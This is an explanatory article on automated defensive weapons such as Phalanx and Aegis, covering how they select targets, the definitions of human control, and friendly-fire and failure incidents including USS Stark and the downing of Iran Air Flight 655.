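# Automated defensive weapon systems and human control over the use of force

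## How a defensive weapon can fire without a person choosing the target

Some weapons that protect ships, bases, vehicles and cities can find an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and shoot at it before any person has picked it out. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against other weapons in flight. They are a type of autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Dutch peace organisation PAX observes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the early air defence types raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. The usual explanation is that they fire only at a narrow class of targets, in a limited area, while a person watches.

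### From contact mines to ship guns

The mine is the simplest weapon of this sort. A naval contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, and the sailor who laid it, perhaps months earlier, does not choose which hull. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons for this reason. As early as 1907, a Hague treaty required moored contact mines to become harmless if they broke loose, which limited where a mine could still explode after its owner had lost track of it.

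Shooting at aircraft is harder, because the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. During the Second World War engineers automated that calculation, using radar to follow the aircraft and a computer to work out where to point the gun. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) identifies the Mark 56, developed during the war by Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory, as the first automatic air defence system. Radars and computers have improved a great deal since then, but SIPRI judges that the operating principle is the same. The oldest model still in use when SIPRI did its survey was the Soviet S-75 Dvina missile system, which dates from 1957.

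By the 1970s navies faced missiles that flew fast and close to the water, and they turned to guns that could run a whole engagement unaided, from detecting a target to firing and checking the result. The American Phalanx is the best known. Landmines aside, autonomy took hold at sea and in the air because these are generally simpler settings than land, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots notes in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022).

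In 2017, SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. Far fewer countries make them; the United States had produced 11 different systems and Russia 8. The count does not show how many of the 89 countries let the systems fire without human approval, and SIPRI found too little public information on rules of engagement to compare national practice in detail.

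### The steps of an engagement

An engagement has six steps: detect, track, classify, decide, fire and assess.

A radar detects an object by sending out radio signals and picking up the reflections. A computer links successive reflections into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and heading. The system then classifies the track, which means judging what kind of object it represents. According to SIPRI, air defence systems generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity. An object meets the weapon's targeting parameters if it is approaching on a path that would hit the defended point, at a speed within a set range, even if it is not a missile.

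Crews therefore also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system and mark zones where it is safe to fire. Many missile defence systems carry IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. IFF cannot confirm that an aircraft is hostile, because one that fails to answer may be a civilian aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder. Most close-in weapons, the short-range guns and missiles that serve as a last line of defence, lack IFF.

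The fourth step is to decide which object to deal with first and whether to fire at it. A close-in weapon generally ranks the most imminent threat first. A system that defends a wide area may instead estimate where each rocket will land and leave alone those that will hit nothing of value. After the weapon fires, the crew or the computer has to assess whether the target is still coming, and if it is, the cycle starts again.

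A machine can take over every one of these steps, and does some of them much better than people can. The British Rapier missile system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching, according to figures SIPRI collected, and the Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at the same time. Nobody seriously proposes going back to tracking by hand, but people disagree about the decision to fire, and the official definitions also depend on that decision.

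### In, on and out of the loop

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The system may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. An operator-supervised system selects targets itself, but its operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

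People outside the Pentagon more often talk about a "loop" of decision-making. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, roughly matches the Pentagon's terms to the "loop" terms as follows.

| Type of system | Who selects the target | The operator's part | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Must choose the target before the weapon engages it | In the loop |
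| Operator-supervised | The weapon, within its targeting parameters | Watches, and can stop an engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon, within its targeting parameters | Activates the weapon | Out of the loop |

The primer's categories only partly match the directive's. The primer separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches a screen is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the directive, even though a human is on the loop. The directive does not cover mines, but the ICRC's definition does.

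Under the Department of Defense's definition, an operator can select a single target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A captain who sets a gun to fire at anything approaching at high speed has therefore not selected a target, however carefully the captain chose the settings. The captain has approved a description, which the ICRC calls a "target profile", and the weapon will apply force to whatever fits it.

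The same machine can also move between categories. Air defence systems commonly offer one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives an example from outside air defence. The American company Anduril makes attack drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Whether a weapon is autonomous in use therefore depends on what its operators allow as well as what it can do. The definitions may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it yearly afterwards.

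### Five limits

A person who approves a target description instead of a specific target doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons. The user is accountable for the result even though the environment triggers the weapon.

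In the ICRC's view, the law therefore requires a commander to judge in advance whether each strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Nobody could do this for an unrestricted weapon in a busy place. The task is manageable only if the number of possible outcomes is reduced, and five limits do this in existing defensive weapons.

Militaries mostly use these weapons against materiel targets, which are objects rather than people, and specifically against objects that are military by nature. A missile in flight is never a civilian object, but a lorry might carry ammunition in the morning and flour in the afternoon, and its cargo can't be identified from its speed and shape.

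A weapon is also limited by the area it covers and the time it is switched on. A close-in weapon covers the space around one ship or base, and many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, but a missile battery may cover a city or a stretch of border, so it has to sort many more objects. A crew can switch a gun on when it expects an attack and off afterwards. An old-fashioned mine cannot be switched off, which is a large part of why mines keep killing people after wars end.

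On the open sea in wartime, very few things fly low and fast straight at a warship. This is a structured environment, meaning that few kinds of object appear in it and those that meet the weapon's parameters are almost always threats. In less structured settings, militaries can sometimes add structure by using barriers to keep civilians out or by closing the airspace.

The fifth limit is supervision. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

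These five limits depend on one another. The limit on targets is a limit on speeds and headings, so it restricts the weapon to missiles only as long as nothing else in the area moves like one. A friendly aircraft that strays into the zone on the wrong heading could be fired on. Designers seem to understand this. SIPRI compared Phalanx with its land-based version, the Centurion C-RAM, and found that the gun at sea can also engage fast attack craft, while the gun on land can engage only incoming projectiles. This is apparently because land is a less structured environment, where the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher.

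These limits describe how militaries mostly behave now rather than a single settled body of law. The ICRC thinks they leave some concerns unaddressed even now, and it sees states loosening the constraints on where autonomous weapons operate and what they may attack. It wants a treaty that makes such limits binding, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Four points of control

Human control is people's ability to decide when and where force is used, and against what, either beforehand or at the moment of firing. People have four opportunities to exercise this control over a defensive weapon.

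People first exercise control over the weapon during its design and approval. Engineers choose its sensors and the range of objects it can treat as targets, and the officials who test and approve it set the standard it must meet. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires displays that make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. It also requires a system to end an engagement or request further instructions if it cannot complete the engagement within the intended time and area.

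Later, usually on deployment, a crew sets the weapon's parameters. The crew can raise or lower the speeds at which an object qualifies as a target, enter the flight paths of known aircraft and draw the zones in which the weapon may fire. The weapon then acts on these earlier judgements, including any mistakes in them, when there may be no time for a person to make new ones. Even a setting that was right when the crew entered it can be wrong a few days later if the air traffic has changed.

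The third point is activation, when a commander decides whether to switch the weapon on and in which mode. SIPRI found that commanders keep this decision in all air defence systems. Activation is the last step a person must take before the weapon can fire by itself. After that, the weapon will fire unless a person intervenes, and this veto is the fourth point.

An operator's power to veto an attack is useful only if the operator has a real chance to use it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that supervision requires the operator to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a working communication link or a physical control. Even when these conditions are met, the ICRC warns against relying too heavily on supervision, because operators can lose track of the situation and are prone to automation bias, the tendency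 to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Training and better displays can help with both problems, but they cannot do much to give operators more time, which depends largely on the geometry of the engagement.

### How much time there is

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the curve of the Earth. For an antenna at height *h*, the distance to the horizon is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the lower atmosphere, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one, roughly 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, this comes to 4.12√*h*. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up:

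radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 92 seconds. At 750 m/s, it takes about 37 seconds.

Those times are best cases, because they assume that the radar picks up the missile the instant it clears the horizon and that the crew is awake and watching. All six steps and the flight of whatever the ship fires back have to fit into the interval. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 m would add about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 10 against the faster one. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, a crew that handles them one by one has about nine seconds for each. A saturation attack exploits this limit by sending more weapons than the defender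 can handle in turn.

A person can still do something useful in 92 seconds, and perhaps in 37. But at the last line of defence, the slower missile covers the final 1.5 km in 5 seconds and the faster one in 2. Rapier's six seconds from detection to launch would be too long in either case. An operator who had to notice the missile, understand the display and approve the shot would nearly always be too late, and one who had to notice an error and cancel the shot would do little better.

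A crew does not always have to decide in a hurry. An airliner at 10,000 m comes over the same ship's horizon at about 430 km and, at 250 m/s, would take nearly half an hour to arrive. A real radar may not reach that far, and a crew may not use the time well. But the case for letting a machine fire on its own is strongest for low, fast missiles close to the ship, and it weakens quickly as the target gets higher, slower or further away.

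For a close-in weapon, then, people have to exercise control mostly before it fires. Whether that is enough depends on what one thinks control is for. The US position, as the Congressional Research Service explains it, is that human judgement over the use of force requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Sound settings and a considered activation could meet that requirement. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which presents the ICRC's position, rejects part of this, arguing that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use and that autonomous systems may need to work at human speed. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, go further, arguing that air defence systems have already made human control meaningless in some situations.

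The ICRC's proposed treaty would restrict supervised weapons of this type, not ban them. The ICRC is not asking for a literal requirement of human speed, which would rule out any gun that has to act within two seconds. An operator cannot realistically veto each shot from such a gun, but can watch the surrounding traffic over minutes and take the gun out of automatic mode when a friendly helicopter is approaching.

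## Phalanx: a ship's gun that finds and fires at missiles by itself

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on the same mounting as its radars and computer. It gives a warship a last chance to destroy a missile or low-flying aircraft that has got past the ship's longer-range weapons. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, describes it as the most numerous close-in weapon in the world, with about 900 built for 22 navies by February 2007.

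### Why the Navy wanted it

A ship's longer-range weapons use up part of the short time a crew has to stop an anti-ship missile, so the last defense has to work in seconds. According to Kunstmann's article for the Navy, *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), close-in weapons are meant to respond automatically, faster than a person can react.

In January 1973 the Navy tried a simpler approach, fitting the warship USS Coontz with two Army anti-aircraft guns closely related to the one Phalanx uses. A sailor aimed one of them through a sight that calculated how far ahead of the target to shoot, and was told the range by telephone. A modified version of an existing fire-control system aimed the other. NavWeaps reports that the Navy found both ineffective against aircraft and replaced them around 1977. Since the Navy continued to use this type of gun, the problem was probably the aiming.

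Phalanx combines every step of an engagement in one unit. It needs little from the ship except electrical power and cooling water, so the Navy could bolt it onto supply ships that had no other means of stopping a missile. It should also keep working if a hit elsewhere on the ship knocks out the main radars.

Sea trials aboard USS King in 1973 showed that the first prototype's design needed more work. Two years later the Navy mounted another prototype on an empty hulk and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. In 1977 a third unit, aboard USS Bigelow, exceeded the Navy's reliability and maintenance requirements and picked out small, missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy radar jamming. Production began in 1978, and the carrier USS Coral Sea received the first installation in 1980, according to the US Navy's public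 fact file *MK 15* (2021).

The gun was less dependable in everyday service. Navy figures for 1997 to 1999, cited by NavWeaps, show that it was available only 72 to 81% of the time. The trials had also mainly tested whether Phalanx could find and hit a missile, but its worst firing accidents have involved friendly ships and aircraft nearby.

### One automatic engagement

The search radar measures each object's range, direction, speed, heading and height. According to published descriptions, the computer then applies three main tests. The object must be getting closer to the ship. It must be able to hit the ship, either on its current course or by turning. Its speed must also fall between a minimum and a maximum, which the crew can adjust within limits built into the system.

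None of these tests checks whether the object is friendly, and Phalanx, like most close-in weapons, has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A friendly jet that flies low and fast towards the ship can therefore pass all three tests.

If several objects pass, the computer ranks them. NavWeaps reports that the version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9 km and opens fire at about 3.6 km, although other accounts put the first shots nearer 2 km. A missile at 300 m/s travels from 9 km to 3.6 km in 18 seconds, so an operator would have roughly that long to notice that the computer had ranked the wrong object and stop the gun.

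The mounting swings towards the first target, and a second radar with a narrower, more precise view takes over. Once the gun is firing, this radar tracks the bullets as well as the missile. The computer works out how far the stream of bullets is from the target and corrects the aim, a method that FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* calls closed-loop fire control. Anti-aircraft gunners have long corrected their aim in a similar way by watching tracer rounds, but Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second at an object that may be only a few seconds from the ship.

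At that rate, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. Two sailors needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload the original version. Later versions take just under five minutes, which is still far too long during an attack, so the gun has to stop firing as soon as it can. The 1988 version began matching the length of each burst to the type of target, to save ammunition for the next target.

After the kill assessment, the gun either fires again or moves to the next object in the ranking. The assessment is also based on movement, so a shattered missile that keeps falling towards the ship can still count as a threat. This is often sensible, because burning wreckage can do serious damage, but it can also keep the gun firing after the danger has passed.

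The Dutch Goalkeeper, which dates from the same years, works in much the same way but has a heavier 30 mm gun. It reportedly destroys a missile flying at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it. Unlike Phalanx, Goalkeeper has IFF and can rule out friendly aircraft that answer correctly. The US Navy fact file describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can perform all these functions autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with Goalkeeper's capabilities.

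### Automatic, manual and standby

Even in manual mode, the gun searches, applies its tests and identifies a threat by itself, then gives the operator a "recommend fire" signal, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text. The operator decides whether to shoot. In automatic mode the gun fires without waiting for that decision, and the operator, who sits at a panel in the ship's combat information centre, can only override it. Switching from manual to automatic moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. Phalanx also has a standby mode, in which it has power but is not ready to fire.

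The captain sets the ship's normal mode, and the officers on watch can change it as the danger rises or falls. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri kept its four Phalanxes in standby until an Iraqi missile attack, when the crew switched them to automatic, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The guns did not fire, because a British destroyer shot the missile down first.

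Switching to automatic this late keeps the gun from firing at friendly aircraft during quiet periods, which make up most of a warship's time at sea, but it works only if the crew recognises the attack in time. If the crew leaves the gun in automatic, they don't need to recognise the attack, but they must know about every friendly aircraft and ship within range.

On some later installations, the choice is no longer made at the gun's own panel. FAS describes one in which the ship's command system controls the gun's modes and the rules for using them. The training text describes a similar system for the whole ship, which can recommend when to fire each weapon or fire the weapons itself. An officer who sets that system to automatic makes one decision for several weapons, some with a much longer range than Phalanx.

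According to NavWeaps, an early Phalanx had a standard crew of three, while later versions may need only one person at a monitoring station. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, given to the House of Lords in 2023, Watts cited the Royal Navy's Phalanxes as an example of automation already in service. He or she argued that some air defence operators appear to have lost track of what was happening around them as they turned from active controllers into passive supervisors.

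### Boats, helicopters and drones

The Navy has upgraded Phalanx in stages called blocks. Most of the early changes helped the gun hit faster and more agile missiles, but Block 1B also let it shoot at more kinds of targets.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Block 0 (1980) | The original, designed for low-flying missiles |
| Block 1 (1988) | Radar coverage from the horizon to straight overhead, a larger magazine and, later, a higher rate of fire |
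| Block 1A | A new computer to deal with manoeuvring targets, and basic links to the ship's other defences |
| Block 1B (1999) | An infrared camera and longer barrels; small boats, helicopters and drones added as targets |

The infrared camera works by day and night and can follow targets that the original radar and its tests were not designed for, such as a motorboat or a hovering helicopter. This was useful to the Navy because its ships were spending more time near coasts, where an attacker might use a speedboat packed with explosives instead of a missile. By the end of the 2015 financial year, the Navy had converted all its Phalanxes to Block 1B.

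The original parameters rely largely on speed. A high minimum speed excludes nearly all civilian traffic, but it would also exclude the new targets. A minimum low enough to admit an attacking speedboat also admits fishing boats and harbour launches, and a propeller-driven attack drone flies at about the speed of a light aircraft. Heading doesn't help much either, because many innocent vessels in a busy strait point towards a warship at some time. The setting has become less structured, so a list of speeds and headings can no longer substitute for identifying the target.

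Slower targets give people more time. A boat at 20 m/s takes 75 seconds to cover the last 1.5 km, which is long enough for an operator to look at the camera picture and decide. Block 1B lets an operator identify and choose targets by sight. The US Navy's fact file describes the automatic sequence for anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, and lists boats, helicopters and drones separately as additions. There is a good case for reserving the automatic sequence for anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, since boats and helicopters rarely leave an operator short of time.

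### USS Stark, 1987: a gun left in standby

The worst loss of life on a ship with Phalanx happened when the gun did not fire. On 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which the United States was not a combatant. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the Stark, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian vessel. Both hit, killing 37 sailors.

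The formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released in redacted form, reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute. An American radar plane had been reporting the Mirage for about an hour. At about 20:50 the sailor responsible for Phalanx left the combat information centre to go to the toilet, without telling the officer in charge. Stark's own radar then picked up the aircraft. At 21:03 a radar operator asked permission to radio a warning to the pilot, and the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship from 60 km away, but nobody in the room noticed.

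The first missile left the aircraft at 21:07 and struck at 21:09. The second followed within about 30 seconds. Phalanx was in standby throughout. The crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire, and never fired any of them.

In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. The investigators, however, found that nobody had even moved it from standby to manual.

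Brindel's worry about automatic mode was reasonable, though an industry source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* objected that a crew could set the gun to look only for objects moving as fast as a missile. That setting would have protected helicopters and slow transports, but it would have done less for fighters, which can match an Exocet's speed of about 600 mph. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, and American commanders badly wanted to avoid shooting one down by mistake.

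None of this explains why the gun was in standby, however. A crew that feared firing on a friendly aircraft by accident could have used manual mode, in which the gun could not fire without an operator's consent. Officials told the newspaper that in manual mode it should still have sounded an alarm when its radar was tracking something.

Whether Phalanx would have saved the ship is less certain. The gun had an intermittent fault, which investigators later traced to a badly connected wire. The crew had not test-fired it for eight weeks, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. The missiles also came from close to the edge of the arc the gun could cover. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attack.

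The Navy blamed the officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the Navy's report as finding that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed". The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports a letter in which Brindel admitted failings in the watch but insisted that the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. Even if Brindel was right about the equipment, the crew had about four minutes between the Mirage's turn and the first hit, which is ample time to change a gun's mode. The failure was in human decisions and the setting they left in place, so the gun never applied its parameters.

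### USS El Paso and USS Jarrett: rounds that hit other ships

In October 1989 the cargo ship USS El Paso was firing its Phalanx at a target drone in an exercise off the US East Coast. According to the published account, the gun hit the drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea, because the wreck still counted as a threat. Some rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

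Here the parameters could not distinguish a falling wreck from an attack. All three of the gun's main tests also concern the target, and none concerns what lies beyond it. NavWeaps gives the effective range of Phalanx as about 1.5 km, but a round that misses can travel as far as 5.5 km. The people running the exercise were responsible for keeping friendly ships out of that larger area.

Even a successful hit can be dangerous at such short range. In an earlier exercise, in February 1983, Phalanx destroyed a drone, and the wreckage bounced off the water into the frigate USS Antrim, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

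A similar accident happened in combat on 25 February 1991, while American and British warships were shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, injuring no one. Most bounced off and left dents, but one went through a bulkhead and crossed a guest cabin.

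The accounts differ on why the Missouri fired chaff. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the accident during the Iraqi missile attack and says that Jarrett's gun "malfunctioned", without identifying a fault. The War Zone places it later the same day, during a false alarm. In that version, the crew of a British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri's chaff then drifted between the two American ships, in front of Jarrett's gun, which was already in automatic mode.

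If the second version is right, automatic mode put the Missouri at risk when there was no missile to stop, and "malfunction" may be the wrong word. Chaff is designed to look like something else on radar, so the gun may have worked as intended but been given a misleading echo. Either way, automatic mode was a poor choice where a friendly ship was launching decoys across the line of fire, because the decoys put false targets into the otherwise structured environment of the open sea.

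### Yugiri, 1996: an order to fire too early

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx, which hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew rescued them.

The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the next day that officials had stopped all live firing and that a Japanese navy official had suggested a mechanical problem. That October, the Japanese inquiry found instead that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before contacting the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

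The order mattered so much because the gun's tests could not distinguish the aircraft from the target, which was on the same heading at the same speed. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on news reports and unofficial sources, puts the aircraft at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it. If those figures are right, the target trailed the aircraft by about half a minute. The crew had to hold fire until the aircraft was clear, then shoot during the short interval that followed.

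A person decided when to fire, and that decision was the mistake. Requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented this accident, because an officer had in effect given it. The gunnery officer did not know where the aircraft was. A radio call would have supplied that information, and IFF might also have helped. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that the cameras on later versions of Phalanx let a crew identify a target by sight, which makes this kind of mistake less likely if someone checks the image.

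### USS Gravely, 2024: a missile within a nautical mile

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely was in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking merchant ships and warships for months. A Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer before Phalanx destroyed the missile. A senior defence official confirmed this in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Nobody reported any damage or injuries.

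Until then, American destroyers had intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, and this was the first time in the campaign that a destroyer had needed Phalanx. The Navy has not explained why the outer defences did not stop the missile. The official who spoke to Navy Times declined to comment on that but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

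The gun worked as its designers intended. The missile fitted the parameters well, since Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*). At that speed, a missile one nautical mile away is about six seconds from the ship.

Officials would not discuss how the crew made the shot, so it is not publicly known whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. Automatic is likely because there was so little time, but manual is possible if an operator was already watching the missile and waiting for the signal to fire. In either case, somebody aboard had taken the gun out of standby before the missile arrived, which nobody aboard the Stark had done.

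## Aegis warships: the airliner of 1988 and the Navy jet of 2024

Phalanx protects the ship that carries it, but Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can protect a group of ships and fire at aircraft many miles away. The longer range usually gives a crew minutes instead of seconds to decide. It also covers many more objects that are not missiles, such as airliners and the Navy's own jets, so the crew has to use those minutes to identify each object. Crews of American cruisers misidentified aircraft in 1988 and 2024, and both times the captain decided to fire.

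### What Aegis can and cannot tell a crew

The Navy built Aegis because its older systems could not cope with saturation attacks, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explains in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Aegis combines radar, computers and missiles in one system that covers everything "from detection to kill", in the words of the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*.

The Aegis radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can search, follow more than 100 objects and guide missiles at the same time. Computers called Command and Decision merge data from several sensors into one track for each object, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships. Ships also share tracks by radio. They used a network called Link 11 in the 1980s and use Link 16 today.

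An operator can select any track on a console and read its number, course, speed, altitude and IFF reply. IFF has several modes, including Mode II for military aircraft and Mode III for civilian aircraft. Military aircraft can also use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not show that an aircraft is harmless.

Aegis measures an object's position and movement very well, but it gives only indirect evidence of what the object is. The radar operators on the cruiser USS Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that humans still had to make that judgement.

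### Rules written in advance

An Aegis crew can set in advance if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. If a track has a given combination of speed, altitude, heading and identity, the system responds in the way the crew has chosen.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by a former Pentagon official, describes four Aegis firing modes. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out how to hit the target, but an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile launches. Auto-Special is the only mode that fires at whatever meets the rules unless someone stops it.

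A crew can combine these modes, for example with one rule that allows Auto-Special against low, fast missiles and another that keeps a person in the loop for aircraft. This is more flexible than setting a whole weapon to automatic, but the crew has to anticipate in more detail what it will meet.

Former US deputy defence secretary Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the automatic mode exists for raids too large for human operators to handle. He adds that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended area.

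Rules for identifying aircraft matter as well as rules for firing on them. In 1988 the crew of Vincennes labelled an aircraft that had just left the Iranian coast "unknown, assumed enemy", following an instruction that the Navy has not made public. The label did not authorise anyone to shoot, but it meant the crew treated the aircraft as a possible attacker until they had a reason not to.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

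On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, published in redacted form as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's Aegis tapes, which recorded every track second by second and the buttons that most operators pressed, so it could compare the system's data with what the crew said they had seen. The tapes did not record what the captain and his two closest advisers had called up on their own displays.

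A warship can have close to half an hour's warning of an airliner at cruising height. The 1988 airliner was still climbing from a runway less than 50 nautical miles away and heading almost straight for Vincennes. The ship detected it at 06:47 GMT. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat later and decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after that.

He also had to deal with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed at 06:50, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre.

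#### The false F-14

The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable when the aircraft appeared. The timetable listed Flight 655 for 06:20, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late. At about 06:50 he reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on one of the large screens.

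Flight 655 had sent only a Mode III reply, and the main system recorded only that. The inquiry traced the error to a separate IFF unit, which picked up replies from a small area that the operator selected and that did not move with the aircraft. The operator had placed it over the airliner near Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground could then have sent the Mode II reply. Atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals travel unusually far along the sea surface, so even a signal from the airfield could have reached the ship.

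One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody else in the room disputed its identification as an F-14.

Vincennes and the nearby frigate USS Sides sent nine radio warnings between them. Five were on the military distress frequency, including one addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The others were on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening. Only the warning from Sides, sent about a minute before the missiles hit, included the four-digit code the aircraft was transmitting. Including the code in the other warnings would have made it clearer to the pilot that they were meant for him, and Fogarty recommended adding it to future warnings.

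#### The report of a descent

Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. At 20 miles Rogers held fire, partly because his crew had detected none of the radar signals they expected from an attacking fighter. At the airliner's speed, waiting until it was 10 miles away gave him about another minute and a half.

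During that time another sailor, who kept the picture of the air traffic up to date, began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, though it was still climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout on his console. Rogers mostly followed the battle on the large screens, which could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. He decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

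| | What Aegis recorded | What the captain heard or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III only | Mode II, associated with an F-14 |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet at impact | A descent during the last miles |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | Increasing, as if to attack |
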